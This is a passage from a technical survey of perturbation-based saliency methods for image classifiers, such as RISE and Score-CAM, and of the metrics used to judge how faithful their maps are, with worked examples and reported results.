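An analyst can run this kind of check without any extra passes by splitting the masks in half and making a map from each half. If the two maps have a correlation of $r$, the formula above predicts a correlation of $2r/(1+r)$ between two maps made from the full number of masks. For example, a correlation of 0.6 between the half maps implies 0.75 for the full maps.

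### The query channel

Karakaya and Ercetin ask how many masked runs any method would need to identify the relevant parts of an input. They treat the model as a noisy communication channel. The set of relevant parts is the message, and each masked run transmits a little information about it.

If $k$ of $d$ parts are relevant and all such sets are equally likely, identifying the right set takes

$$H = \log_2 \binom{d}{k} \text{ bits}$$

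Let $C$ be the most information, in bits, that one query can provide on average. Then $N$ queries provide at most $NC$ bits, so reliable identification needs at least $H/C$ queries. Karakaya and Ercetin prove that if a method needs more than $C$ bits from each query, its chance of naming the wrong set approaches 1 as the problem and the number of queries grow together. This holds even if the method chooses each mask based on earlier results. For a linear model with Gaussian noise, they also prove that exhaustive search succeeds when the method needs less than $C$ bits from each query.

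A 7 by 7 grid has about 1.9 million possible sets of 5 relevant cells, so finding the right one takes about 21 bits of information. A 14 by 14 grid has about 2.3 billion sets, which takes about 31 bits. The finer map therefore needs about 50% more queries, if each query provides the same amount of information.

That amount depends on the noise. In the linear model, each visible cell adds a fixed amount to the score, and Gaussian noise is added to the total. For a given mask, one query provides

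$$\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2\!\left(1 + \frac{\text{variance due to the cells}}{\text{variance of the noise}}\right) \text{ bits}$$

If the two variances are equal, this is half a bit, and the minimum is about 42 queries for the coarse grid and 62 for the fine one. If the noise variance is ten times larger, the minimums are about 300 and 450.

These numbers depend on assumptions that rarely hold for a photograph. A classifier normally returns the same score each time it gets the same masked image, so most of the "noise" is the part of its behaviour that a sum of separate effects can't describe. The size of that part varies by model and photograph. The number of relevant cells may also change with the grid. If an object covers 5 cells on the coarse grid, it covers about 20 on the fine one, and identifying any 20 cells out of 196 takes about 90 bits. The real requirement would be lower, because the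 cells of one object lie next to each other, which makes most sets of 20 implausible.

In a test with 12 parts, of which 2 were relevant, exhaustive search began to succeed at about the predicted number of queries. Lasso regression, which represents LIME, needed more queries, and ordinary regression, which represents KernelSHAP, needed the most. A method's analysis can therefore waste information that its runs contain.

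Karakaya and Ercetin also used a photograph of an astronaut and an artificial model whose output was the total brightness of the face plus random noise. With 300 queries, regression recovered the face well when the image had far fewer than 150 superpixels, but poorly as the number approached 300. They interpret this as the information limit. But part of the failure may simply be that regression becomes unstable when it has almost as many unknowns as observations.

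Karakaya and Ercetin's analysis covers the regressions behind LIME and KernelSHAP and leaves other perturbation methods to future work. It doesn't set a minimum number of masks for RISE, which estimates an average for each pixel and doesn't have to identify a set of relevant cells. RISE also needs more masks on a finer grid, though, because each cell's lead over the background shrinks. If the same total effect is spread evenly over four times as many cells, each cell's lead falls to a quarter. With the original formula and a similar average score, detecting that lead as reliably takes about 16 times as many masks.

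### Grouping and selecting masks

Many channels in a layer have similar activation maps, so Score-CAM repeats much of its work. Group-CAM combines the channels into groups before masking:

1. Run the model on the whole image and compute Grad-CAM's gradient weight for each channel.
2. Divide the channels into 32 groups, keeping neighbouring channels together.
3. In each group, multiply the activation maps by their weights, add them up and set negative values to zero.
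4. Set the lowest 70% of the values to zero, rescale the result to run from 0 to 1 and enlarge it to make a mask.
5. Blend the image with a heavily blurred copy, using the mask to decide what stays sharp, and run the model.
6. Subtract the blurred copy's score from the result, and use the difference as the mask's weight in the final sum.

On ResNet50, Group-CAM needs 32 masked runs instead of Score-CAM's 2,048. In the timings of Zhang and colleagues, it was about 27 times as fast as Score-CAM and 425 times as fast as RISE, but took three times as long as Grad-CAM.

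They also used 5,000 photographs to test how many groups the method needs. Their score combined the results of adding and removing pixels in order of importance, with higher scores being better.

| Groups | Combined score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50.51 |
| 8 | 53.65 |
| 32 | 54.17 |
| 256 | 54.56 |

With one group, the map is close to Grad-CAM's. Going from 1 group to 32 raised the score by 3.66 points, and going from 32 to 256 added only 0.39. By this measure, most of Score-CAM's masks may be unnecessary.

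Using fewer runs this way brings back the dependence on gradients that Score-CAM was designed to avoid. If a channel's gradient vanishes, the channel is left out of its group's mask, so no masked run tests it. The channels are also grouped by their order in the layer, not by what they respond to, so one mask may combine unrelated features and give them a single score. Because the gradient weights depend on the class, each additional class needs new masks and another 32 runs.

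Other methods select their masks more carefully. SISE discards channels by their gradients, which carries the same risk. ViT-CX and TIS instead cluster similar maps, which cuts ViT-CX's masked runs on ViT-B/16 to about a twelfth. Clustering needs no gradients, but it assumes that masks with similar shapes produce similar scores. This can fail if a small difference between two masks determines whether a crucial feature is visible.

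Koprolin and colleagues adapted ViT-CX to Aurora by clustering places instead of channels. They hide each cluster once and record how much the target falls, so the method needs one masked run per cluster. Because they never hide two clusters together, this is occlusion with irregular patches, and it can miss duplicated evidence just as ordinary occlusion can.

### Choosing RISE's masks less randomly

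The simplest way to reduce the number of forward passes in RISE is to use larger cells, but this makes the map less detailed. Sakowicz's Voronoi meshes are meant to recover some of that detail. He also guaranteed that every mask leaves part of the image visible. He expected this to help mainly in the first runs at very low $p$, since a few masks that hide the whole image matter less as the total grows. At RISE's usual settings, it would not reduce the number of passes.

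Another approach is to choose the combinations systematically. A simple design follows each mask with its opposite, which shows what the first one hid. Every pixel is then visible in exactly half the runs, so a constant score adds no noise. In the four-cell example, this lowers the variance of the gap between the ear and the lawn by about a quarter. Using ordinary random masks and subtracting the average score from each score is simpler and lowers it by about half. Fel and colleagues use a more elaborate design, an evenly spread sequence, for Sobol indices. Any such design makes the runs dependent on one another, so the standard-error formula for independent masks no longer applies.

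Sakowicz also describes GLAS, a method inspired by RISE that places smooth, Gaussian-shaped windows on a regular grid. One version gradually excludes areas it has already found important, so that a second object of the same class can appear on the map. Fixed windows remove the random variation between runs. But if each forward pass shows only one window, the method can't detect features that the model needs to see together.

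### Masking inside the network

Most of the computation in a CNN happens before the last activation maps. A method that masks those maps can compute them once and then repeat only the layers that follow. Ablation-CAM masks one channel at a time. Recipro-CAM keeps one position at a time, across all channels, and sets the other positions to zero. It needs no gradients and one partial run per position, which is 49 runs on ResNet50 and 196 on VGG16.

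On some networks even these runs are unnecessary. After its last convolutional layer, ResNet50 only averages each activation map and computes weighted sums of the averages. If only position $(i,j)$ keeps its activations, the logit of class $c$, leaving out the bias, is

$$z_c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_k w_k^c A_{ij}^k = \frac{M_c(i,j)}{Z}$$

With logits as the target score, masking one position at a time gives the CAM value at that position divided by a constant. The resulting map is the same as CAM's, which takes a single forward pass. VGG16 has further ReLU layers after its last convolutions, so partial runs of that network can reveal effects that a weighted sum would miss.

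Masking late activations instead of the image saves computation, but it also changes what the map measures. Each late activation draws on a wide area of the image, so zeroing the one over a dog's collar may leave information about the collar in others. The resulting map shows which late activations the score depends on. RISE tests pixels directly, but it needs thousands of full forward passes.

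## How the faithfulness of a map is measured

Timing two methods is easy, but comparing the accuracy of their maps is harder because nobody knows in advance which pixels a trained network relies on. Researchers therefore check maps against boxes that people have drawn around objects, or against the model's responses to altered images. Only the second check tests faithfulness, which is how well a map reflects what the model's output depends on, regardless of what a person would look at.

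### Agreement with human labels

The pointing game counts a hit if the highest point of a saliency map lies inside the box that a person drew around the object. The accuracy is the share of hits, averaged over the classes. A map with one correct peak and noise everywhere else still gets a hit, and large objects make hits easy. If the box fills 60% of the photograph, a random point falls inside it 60% of the time.

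The energy-based pointing game of Wang and colleagues uses the whole map $L$ and measures what share of its total lies inside the box:

$$\text{Proportion} = \frac{\sum_{u \in \text{box}} L(u)}{\sum_{u} L(u)}$$

They left out photographs in which the object filled more than half the picture. The result also depends on the map's zero point. In the four-cell example, a box around the dog contains the muzzle and both ears, with RISE scores of 0.7, 0.5 and 0.5. The lawn, which scores 0.4, is outside the box. The box therefore holds 1.7 of the total of 2.1, or 81%, little more than the 75% that a flat map would get. If the software first rescales the map to run from 0 to 1, the lawn's value becomes zero and the proportion rises to 100%, even though the cells' ranking hasn't changed.

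A high score in either game shows that the map agrees with the person who drew the box. Petsiuk and colleagues give the example of a car on a road. If the classifier uses the road to recognise cars, a correct map marks the road and loses points for it. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar case, in which every X-ray with a tumour also has a small cross at the bottom. A classifier would learn to look for the cross, and a person would probably reject a map that correctly marked it.

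### Deletion and insertion

Petsiuk and colleagues proposed two scores that need no human labels. They compute the deletion score as follows:

1. Rank the pixels by their values in the saliency map.
2. Run the model on the whole image and record the probability of the class.
3. Set the next few most important pixels to zero and run the model again.
4. Repeat until every pixel is zero.
5. Plot the probability against the fraction of pixels removed, and take the area under the curve.

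In the deletion test, a low area under the probability curve is good because the probability fell as soon as the most important pixels were removed. The insertion test starts from a blurred copy of the image and restores the most important pixels first, so a high area is good.

In the four-cell example, where a score of 0.9 requires the muzzle (A) and at least one ear (B or C), RISE ranks the cells A, B, C, D. Removing A lowers the score from 0.9 to 0.1, where it stays. With straight lines between the five points of the curve, the deletion score is

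$$0.25 \times \left(\frac{0.9}{2} + 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.1 + \frac{0.1}{2}\right) = 0.2$$

The table compares this ranking with two worse ones. For simplicity, insertion here starts from an image with all four cells hidden.

| Ranking, most important first | Scores during deletion | Deletion | Scores during insertion | Insertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D | 0.9, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1, 0.1, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.6 |
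| A, D, B, C | 0.9, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.4 |
| D, B, C, A | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.9 | 0.2 |

Deletion doesn't distinguish the correct ranking from one that puts the lawn above both ears, because the model's score has already collapsed once the muzzle is removed. Insertion separates the two rankings because the model's score rises only when the muzzle and an ear are both visible. Both metrics depend only on the order of the pixels, so squaring every value in a RISE map would change neither. They therefore don't measure whether a value twice as high means twice the effect.

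The content that replaces hidden pixels also affects the scores. Petsiuk and colleagues use zeros for deletion and a blurred picture for insertion. They found that blurring raised the insertion scores of all methods. Wang and colleagues describe setting pixels to constant values for both deletion and insertion. For Grad-CAM on VGG16, the RISE paper gives an insertion score of 0.615 and the Score-CAM paper 0.357, so a reader can't compare results across the two papers.

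Comparing scores between models is also risky. Jain and colleagues found that random masking changed a ResNet-50's predictions sooner than a vision transformer's, both on ImageNet and on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny pictures in ten classes. A network this sensitive to any missing patch will tend to get a low deletion score even from a poor map.

### Average Drop and Average Increase

Average Drop and Average Increase need only two runs per photograph. The model sees the whole image and then the image multiplied by its saliency map, which dims whatever the map rates as unimportant. With $Y_i$ for the class score on whole image $i$, $O_i$ for the score on the dimmed copy, and $N$ images,

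$$\text{Average Drop} = \frac{100}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{\max(0,\, Y_i - O_i)}{Y_i}$$

$$\text{Average Increase} = \frac{100}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}[O_i > Y_i]$$

$\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. If one photograph's score falls from 0.8 to 0.6 and another's rises from 0.5 to 0.7, the drops are 25% and 0%, so the Average Drop is 12.5%. One of the two scores rose, so the Average Increase is 50%. A low drop and a high increase are supposed to indicate a good map.

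Poppi, Cornia and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting The Evaluation of Class Activation Mapping for Explainability*, showed how easily a useless map meets this standard. Their Fake-CAM gives every pixel the value 1 except the one in the top left corner, which gets 0. They tested it on all 50,000 ImageNet validation photographs. These are their percentages for VGG16:

| Map | Average Drop (lower is better) | Average Increase (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
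|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake-CAM | 0.15 | 45.51 | 32.87 | 35.70 |
| Grad-CAM | 66.42 | 5.92 | 11.12 | 19.56 |
| Score-CAM | 26.13 | 24.75 | 9.52 | 47.00 |

Fake-CAM had the lowest Average Drop on all six networks in the study and the highest Average Increase on four. Multiplying a photograph by the Fake-CAM map leaves the photograph almost intact, so the score hardly changes. Average Increase counts any rise, however small, so a change that slightly raises or lowers the score at random gets close to 50%.

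The deletion test clearly shows that Fake-CAM is a poor explanation, but the insertion test does so less reliably. Nearly all of Fake-CAM's pixels share the highest value, so the order in which the software restores them doesn't depend on the model. Yet on VGG16, this order got a better insertion score than Grad-CAM's.

To penalise such maps, Poppi and colleagues combine three quantities in one score, the ADCC. Complexity is the average value of the map, so a map that highlights less has lower complexity. Coherency is the correlation between the map and a second map, made from the image after multiplying it by the first. The ADCC is the harmonic mean of coherency, 1 minus complexity, and 1 minus Average Drop, with all three as fractions:

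$$\text{ADCC} = 3\left(\frac{1}{\text{Coherency}} + \frac{1}{1-\text{Complexity}} + \frac{1}{1-\text{Average Drop}}\right)^{-1}$$

Fake-CAM has the highest possible complexity, so its ADCC is almost zero. HalfCAM, a map devised by Domeniconi and colleagues, avoids this penalty by giving every pixel a value of 0.5, except for one pixel at 0 and another at 1. The map is the same for every image, so its coherency is perfect, and its complexity is only 0.5. If dimming the image by half did not lower the model's confidence, the ADCC would be $3/(1 + 2 + 1) = 0.75$. Score-CAM scored between 0.75 and 0.82 in the study by Poppi and colleagues.

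Domeniconi and colleagues also built a test with known answers. They placed circles, squares and triangles on busy backgrounds unrelated to the shape, and trained networks to name the shape with about 99% accuracy. A correct map should mark the shape. They made maps with ten methods, including Score-CAM, and checked which metrics gave the best scores to the maps that matched the shapes. Average Drop had the weakest correlation with the known answers. Those answers are only approximate, because a network might recognise a triangle from one corner, and a map of that corner would score lower for leaving out the rest.

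Many researchers still use the criticised metrics. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) accepts the Fake-CAM criticism, but keeps Average Increase alongside the ADCC and a version of Average Drop that hides the highlighted region instead of showing it. *JAFAR* (2025) reports both Average Drop and Average Increase, with the ADCC as a summary.

### Randomising the model's weights

Another test, which Lu and colleagues applied to CorrRISE, checks whether the map changes when the trained weights are replaced with random ones, usually layer by layer from the output backwards. An edge detector would fail because it produces the same outlines whatever the weights are. Wang and colleagues report that Score-CAM, Grad-CAM and its variant Grad-CAM++ all pass.

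*For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (Møller, Ibragimov and Igel, 2026) measures how much randomising a trained network changes its maps, using the rank correlation between the maps before and after. A value near zero is good, and RISE averaged −0.017 over four networks.

This minimum requirement is especially easy for Score-CAM to meet. Randomizing the model's weights changes the activation maps themselves, so even an unweighted average of those maps would change. Passing the test is therefore weak evidence that Score-CAM's masked runs gave the channels the right weights.

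### Metrics that mask like the methods they test

Deletion, insertion and Average Drop all hide parts of the image, as RISE and Score-CAM do, so a method can score well by sharing a metric's assumptions. For example, grey fill stands out against a bright sky, so RISE may mark the sky as important even if the classifier ignores it in the original photograph. The deletion test then paints the sky grey early, the classifier's confidence falls, and the map scores well. A map that correctly gave the sky no importance would score worse.

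Score-CAM and Average Drop are even more alike. Both mask the input with a map and measure how the model's confidence changes, but Score-CAM does this with each activation map and Average Drop with the finished saliency map. Wang and colleagues describe Average Drop and Average Increase as similar in concept to Score-CAM's weights.

The defence is that the map is meant to predict the effect of hiding pixels. RISE defines importance by the model's scores on masked images, so it is fair to check the map on masked images. A good deletion score also shows that the map predicts the model's response to masks unlike those that produced it. With a 7 by 7 grid and $p = 0.5$, the chance that a RISE mask hides fewer than 5 of the 49 cells is less than one in two billion, whereas every deletion curve begins with nearly complete images. Deletion also removes pixels with hard edges and in one particular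 order.

As in the flatworm example, this defence applies only to claims about masked images, not to claims about the original photograph. It also doesn't make it fair to compare RISE with a gradient method, which isn't designed to predict the effect of large grey holes.

### Disagreement between metrics

If metrics measure the same faithfulness, they should rank explanation methods in the same order. Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, using one small CNN and the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10. They compared four explanation methods and an edge detector, which does not use the model. Their main metric changes 100 pixels one after another and averages the fall in the class probability. They ran it once starting with the most important pixels, where a large fall is good, and once starting with the least important, where the fall should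 be small.

The two orders of removal gave opposite rankings. When Tomsett and colleagues removed the least important pixels first, the edge detector was among the best methods. They explain that it gives low importance to large areas of even colour, and painting these with the average colour removes little information that the model uses. When they removed the most important pixels first, the top-ranked method changed depending on whether they filled the removed pixels with the average colour or random colours.

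They then checked whether each metric ranked the methods consistently from image to image, using Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for chance agreement. Values below 0.65 often count as unreliable. The highest value they found was 0.48, or 0.37 with the edge detector excluded. Another metric correlates each pixel's importance with the effect of changing that pixel alone. Its rank correlation with the scores from removing the most important pixels first was only 0.00 to 0.34.

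Some of this disagreement may not be error. One method may be better than another on some photographs and worse on others, which would lower alpha even with a perfect metric. Removing the most and the least important pixels also tests different parts of the ranking, just as deletion and insertion do in the four-cell example. The edge detector's success is harder to explain in these ways. Tomsett and colleagues present their results as proof that such metrics can be unreliable, not that they always are. They didn't test RISE or Score-CAM. They advise researchers to use several metrics and to repeat these checks on their own model and data. *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* (2024) uses two of the checks to assess metrics.

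### ROAR and ROAD

Deletion, like RISE, gives the model out-of-distribution images. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues measured how much this shift matters in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) by replacing a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour. A ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%, but a new ResNet-50 trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.53%. The remaining tenth of the pixels therefore still contained most of the information a network needs, but the original network couldn't use it.

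Their remedy, ROAR (RemOve And Retrain), works as follows:

1. Make a saliency map for every training and test image.
2. Replace the most important 10% of pixels in each image with the average colour, and repeat with 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%.
3. Train a new network from scratch on each altered set, five times over.
4. Compare its accuracy with that of networks trained after random removal.

A good method should lower accuracy more than random removal does. The comparison takes a lot of computation. Hooker and colleagues had to make 540 altered datasets to test 18 ways of ranking pixels on three collections of photographs.

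Like CAM, ROAR examines a retrained network instead of the original. An artificial example from Hooker and colleagues shows the difference. It has 16 features that share a source of noise, and only four of them carry information about the answer. When Hooker and colleagues removed the twelve uninformative features first, the original linear model soon lost accuracy, while retrained models stayed accurate until the informative features began to be removed. The original model uses the twelve features to cancel the shared noise, so it does depend on them, although Hooker and colleagues treat its early loss of accuracy as a false alarm. ROAR correctly shows that a new model could do without them, which is a fact about the data.

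Duplicated evidence is a problem here too, because a retrained network can use either copy, so accuracy may not fall until both are gone. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this and look for a sudden drop in accuracy at higher levels of removal. ROAR also gives one result for a whole method, so it can't show whether a particular map is faithful.

Later work found that ROAR also favours blurry maps. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) processed finished maps without using the model or the data. This cannot add information about the model, yet it often improved the ROAR scores. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) had already reported that smoothing one method's maps brought its ROAR result level with Grad-CAM's. A likely reason is that a network can infer a scattered missing pixel from its neighbours,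 but not the middle of a large hole. Some of the gains may be real, since blurring may sometimes correct a noisy ranking. But RISE and Score-CAM both produce smooth maps, and that smoothness alone could inflate their ROAR scores.

*Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) traces another criticism to ROAR's use of a single fill colour. ROAD (Remove And Debias), which Rong and colleagues introduced in 2022, fills each missing pixel with a blend of its surroundings plus a little noise, and needs no retraining. The version that Domeniconi and colleagues use removes 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of the pixels. At each level, it takes the class score after removing the least important pixels and subtracts the score after removing the most important ones. It then averages the differences.

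HalfCAM rightly gets a low ROAD score, since its most and least important pixels are arbitrary. ROAD also agreed better than Average Drop with the known answers on the artificial shapes. But like deletion, it tests only the order of the pixels, and Song and colleagues found that it too is biased towards blurry maps. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* calls ROAR one of the more defensible tests of faithfulness because it controls for distribution shift, but notes that the computation it requires has limited it to small experiments.

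### Pedestrian detection and confidence

A deletion score depends on the model's initial confidence. Florez-Zela (2026) measured this effect in *Confidence-Controlled XAI Auditing for Pedestrian Detection under Domain Shift*, using a fixed YOLOv8s object detector on PIE and JAAD, two collections of video from moving vehicles. Florez-Zela chose 300 correctly detected pedestrians from each collection, 100 each at low, medium and high confidence.

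For each pedestrian he cropped the picture to about three times the width and height of the box and made D-RISE maps with 2,000 masks, repeated with five random seeds. He then set the most important pixels to zero in 25 steps, removing up to half of the crop according to his text but 30% according to his table of settings. At each step he recorded the detector's response, which is the confidence of a person detection multiplied by the overlap of its box with the original box. The D-Deletion score is the area under the curve of these responses, and lower is better. The table shows the averages, where $f_0$ is the response before any deletion.

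| Collection | Confidence | $f_0$ | D-Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIE | Low | 0.338 | 0.083 |
| PIE | Medium | 0.577 | 0.125 |
| PIE | High | 0.742 | 0.200 |
| JAAD | Low | 0.229 | 0.039 |
| JAAD | Medium | 0.434 | 0.063 |
| JAAD | High | 0.742 | 0.161 |

D-RISE gets its worst D-Deletion scores on confident detections, largely because a curve that starts at 0.742 has more area under it than one of the same shape that starts at 0.229. The rank correlation between $f_0$ and D-Deletion was 0.76 overall, 0.70 in PIE and 0.82 in JAAD. Dividing each D-Deletion average by its $f_0$ removes most of the trend, and the resulting values range from 0.22 to 0.27 for PIE and from 0.15 to 0.22 for JAAD. Florez-Zela also tried dividing the scores of individual pedestrians this way, but the results were unstable when the detector hardly responded to the crop.

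He therefore compared pedestrians from the two collections whose $f_0$ fell in the same range. In the three ranges between 0.2 and 0.8, PIE still had higher scores, by 0.034, 0.043 and 0.048, and all three differences were statistically significant. The differences below 0.2 and above 0.8 were not significant. So in the middle ranges, the collections still differ when confidence is roughly equal. The maps may be the cause, but the pedestrians in the two collections may also differ in size, lighting or how much of them is hidden. Florez-Zela warns against treating the gap as a safety margin and recommends checking explanations separately for each setting in which a detector will operate.

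The same study compares D-RISE with EigenCAM, which takes the main pattern of variation in one layer's activations and needs only one forward pass. Over all 600 pedestrians, the mean D-Deletion was 0.112 for D-RISE and 0.350 for EigenCAM. The detector's initial response, $f_0$, averaged about 0.51. Averaged over the curve, the detector therefore kept roughly 22% of that response when pixels were deleted in the order given by D-RISE, and 69% with EigenCAM's order.

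The gap is large, but the comparison favors D-RISE. Here D-RISE weights its masks by the same response that the deletion curve records, and it hides pixels with the same zeros. EigenCAM ignores which detection it is supposed to explain. EigenCAM's scores also rose with $f_0$, with a rank correlation of 0.74, so the link with confidence comes from the metric rather than from D-RISE.

### Optimising insertion and deletion directly

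Møller and colleagues take insertion and deletion as the definition of a good map and train a network, Ra-NEM, to do well on them. The classifier under study stays fixed. Training repeats these steps:

1. Predict an importance value for every pixel from the classifier's internal activations.
2. Choose a number $k$ at random and keep the $k$ pixels that rank highest, after adding some random noise to the values.
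3. Replace the other pixels with zeros, a blurred copy or noise, and run the classifier.
4. Adjust the explanation network to raise the probability of the class that the classifier originally chose.

The average over random values of $k$ is the area under the insertion curve, so the training optimizes the metric directly. Møller and colleagues derive that the deletion area is 1 minus the insertion area if both use the same fill. This holds for their formula, which removes the least important pixels first, but not for the original deletion score. In the four-cell table, two rankings have the same deletion score of 0.2 but insertion scores of 0.6 and 0.4.

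They tested 1,000 ImageNet photographs and did use the original order of removal, with zeros for deletion and blur for insertion. The "Faith." column gives the insertion score minus the deletion score, so higher is better. Integrated Gradients, in the last column, averages gradients along a path from a baseline to the image.

| Model | RISE | Ra-NEM | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 0.568 | 0.607 | 0.397 |
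| VGG16 | 0.532 | 0.395 | 0.313 |
| ViT | 0.336 | 0.506 | 0.456 |
| ConvNeXt, a newer CNN | 0.253 | 0.468 | 0.332 |
| Average | 0.422 | 0.494 | 0.374 |

RISE scored best of the nine methods on VGG16, ahead of Ra-NEM, the network trained for the purpose. Møller and colleagues suggest that Ra-NEM sometimes fails because it predicts a map without testing the particular image. RISE did much worse on the ViT and ConvNeXt, which both begin by dividing the image into patches. The suggested reason is that RISE's smooth maps suit older CNNs better.

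They also recalculated the scores for ConvNeXt with a single type of fill at a time:

| Fill | RISE | Ra-NEM | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 0.266 | 0.429 | 0.138 |
| Zeros | 0.267 | 0.466 | 0.191 |
| Blur | 0.198 | 0.261 | 0.160 |

Ra-NEM's lead over RISE shrinks from 0.199 when the fill is zeros to 0.063 when it is blur. Møller and colleagues conclude that the scores depend on the fill but the ranking appears stable. The ranking is stable within this table, where RISE beats Integrated Gradients in every row. But in the main ConvNeXt results, RISE loses to Integrated Gradients, 0.253 to 0.332. Those results use blur for insertion and zeros for deletion, and this combination may have reversed the order.

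A network trained on a metric could learn to exploit the metric's artefacts, such as a fill that happens to confuse the classifier. Ra-NEM's scores on ConvNeXt provide some evidence against this for individual fills. Versions trained with only noise, only zeros or only blur scored 0.465, 0.464 and 0.450, compared with 0.468 for the version trained with all three.

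## What tests of RISE and Score-CAM have found

Petsiuk and colleagues compared RISE with LIME, occlusion and several white-box methods, and Wang and colleagues compared Score-CAM with seven methods, including RISE. Each team found that its own method did best on most measures. Later tests by other researchers had more mixed results, and the largest recent one does not include Score-CAM.

### RISE's original results

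Petsiuk and colleagues measured deletion, where lower is better, and insertion, where higher is better, on ImageNet's validation photographs.

| Method | Masked runs | ResNet50 deletion | ResNet50 insertion | VGG16 deletion | VGG16 insertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RISE | 8,000 (ResNet50) or 4,000 (VGG16) | 0.108 | 0.727 | 0.098 | 0.666 |
| LIME | 1,000 | 0.122 | 0.694 | 0.101 | 0.617 |
| Grad-CAM | None | 0.123 | 0.677 | 0.109 | 0.615 |
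| Occlusion | About 441 | 0.142 | 0.662 | 0.116 | 0.592 |

RISE has the best score in every column. But it used eight times as many runs as LIME on ResNet50 and four times as many on VGG16, so part of its lead over LIME may come from the extra runs. The smallest lead, 0.003 for deletion on VGG16, is hardly larger than RISE's standard deviation of 0.0025 across three sets of masks. That standard deviation measures only the variation caused by random masks, not how much the scores would change with a different set of photographs.

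Petsiuk and colleagues say the scores are better for ResNet50 and attribute this to its being a better classifier. Insertion scores are better on ResNet50, but every method's deletion score is worse. Higher confidence alone would produce this pattern, because a more confident network tends to have more area under both curves, as the confident pedestrian detections did.

The pointing game, which checks only where a map's highest point falls, gave a less one-sided result on photographs from the PASCAL VOC and MS COCO collections. The table compares RISE with the best white-box method in each case.

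| Network | Collection | RISE | Best white-box method |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | PASCAL VOC | 87.3% | 80.0% (c-MWP) |
| VGG16 | MS COCO | 50.7% | 49.6% (c-MWP) |
| ResNet50 | PASCAL VOC | 88.9% | 90.6% (CAM) |
| ResNet50 | MS COCO | 55.6% | 58.4% (CAM) |

c-MWP, which traces importance backwards through the network's layers, also beat RISE on ResNet50, so RISE came third on that network in both collections. CAM has no result for VGG16 because it doesn't fit that network's architecture. Petsiuk and colleagues ran only RISE themselves and took the white-box figures from an earlier paper on the same networks.

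### Score-CAM's original results

Wang and colleagues ran their tests on VGG16. They used 2,000 ImageNet photographs to measure Average Drop and Average Increase, and another 500, each with a single labelled box, for the energy-based pointing game. "Mask" in the table is a method that searches for the mask that most affects the output.

| Measure | Mask | RISE | Grad-CAM | Grad-CAM++ | Score-CAM |
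|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average Drop (lower is better) | 63.5% | 47.0% | 47.8% | 45.5% | 31.5% |
| Average Increase (higher is better) | 5.3% | 14.0% | 19.6% | 18.9% | 30.6% |
| Share of the map's total inside the box | 56.1% | 36.3% | 48.1% | 49.3% | 63.7% |

Score-CAM leads on all three measures. For the first two, Wang and colleagues changed the usual procedure by blanking out half of the pixels in every picture. This is an improvement, because a map like Fake-CAM can no longer get the best score by keeping almost the whole picture. But Score-CAM still has an advantage over the other methods, because Average Drop is similar to the way Score-CAM calculates its weights.

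RISE had the lowest energy score of the eight methods, 36.3%, below even the plain gradient's 41.3%. Yet it did well in the ordinary pointing game. One possible reason is that RISE maps have a floor, the average score that even irrelevant pixels get, and the energy score counts this as importance outside the object's bounding box.

A made-up example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose that the box covers 30% of the picture, and that a RISE map averages 0.46 inside it and equals the floor, 0.35, everywhere outside. The share inside the box is

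$$\frac{0.3 \times 0.46}{0.3 \times 0.46 + 0.7 \times 0.35} = 0.36$$

This nearly matches the reported figure, even though the map gives no pixel outside the box an importance above its minimum value. Score-CAM's maps have less of this problem because they add up activations that are often zero where a channel's pattern is absent.

Wang and colleagues don't say how they scaled the maps before adding up the values, so the size of the effect in their test is unknown. Rescaling each map from 0 to 1 would remove only part of the floor, because the lowest value in a RISE map usually comes from noise or from evidence against the class, and irrelevant pixels would still be above it. Background noise would also lower RISE's energy score, but that would be a real fault in the method. Subtracting the average score from each run's score before summing the masks, and then setting negative values to zero,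 would separate the effect of the floor from that of noise.

In the same paper, Wang and colleagues found that Score-CAM could locate an object even when the network classified badly. They compared a VGG16 with 22.0% accuracy and one with 90.1% accuracy after further training, and the more accurate network's map was more tightly focused. If a map can find the object in a network that usually gets the label wrong, a high energy score may come from activation maps that respond to objects in general. This makes the energy score harder to interpret as a test of faithfulness, because a high score need not show which parts of the object raised the class score.

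### Why the papers' numbers cannot be combined

Wang and colleagues also measured insertion and deletion for Score-CAM, Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++. Score-CAM scored best on both, with 0.386 for insertion and 0.077 for deletion. They left RISE out of this comparison, although Petsiuk and colleagues had designed both measures to evaluate it.

The deletion scores in the RISE and Score-CAM papers can't reliably be used to rank the two methods. Lower scores are better, and Score-CAM's 0.077 is lower than the 0.098 that the RISE paper reported for RISE on VGG16. But Grad-CAM's 0.089 in the Score-CAM paper is also lower than 0.098, even though Petsiuk and colleagues tested both Grad-CAM and RISE and found RISE better. The table shows how much the scores for one method on VGG16 vary between papers.

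| Source | Grad-CAM insertion | Score-CAM insertion | Score-CAM Average Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Petsiuk and colleagues | 0.615 | Not tested | Not tested |
| Wang and colleagues | 0.357 | 0.386 | 31.5% |
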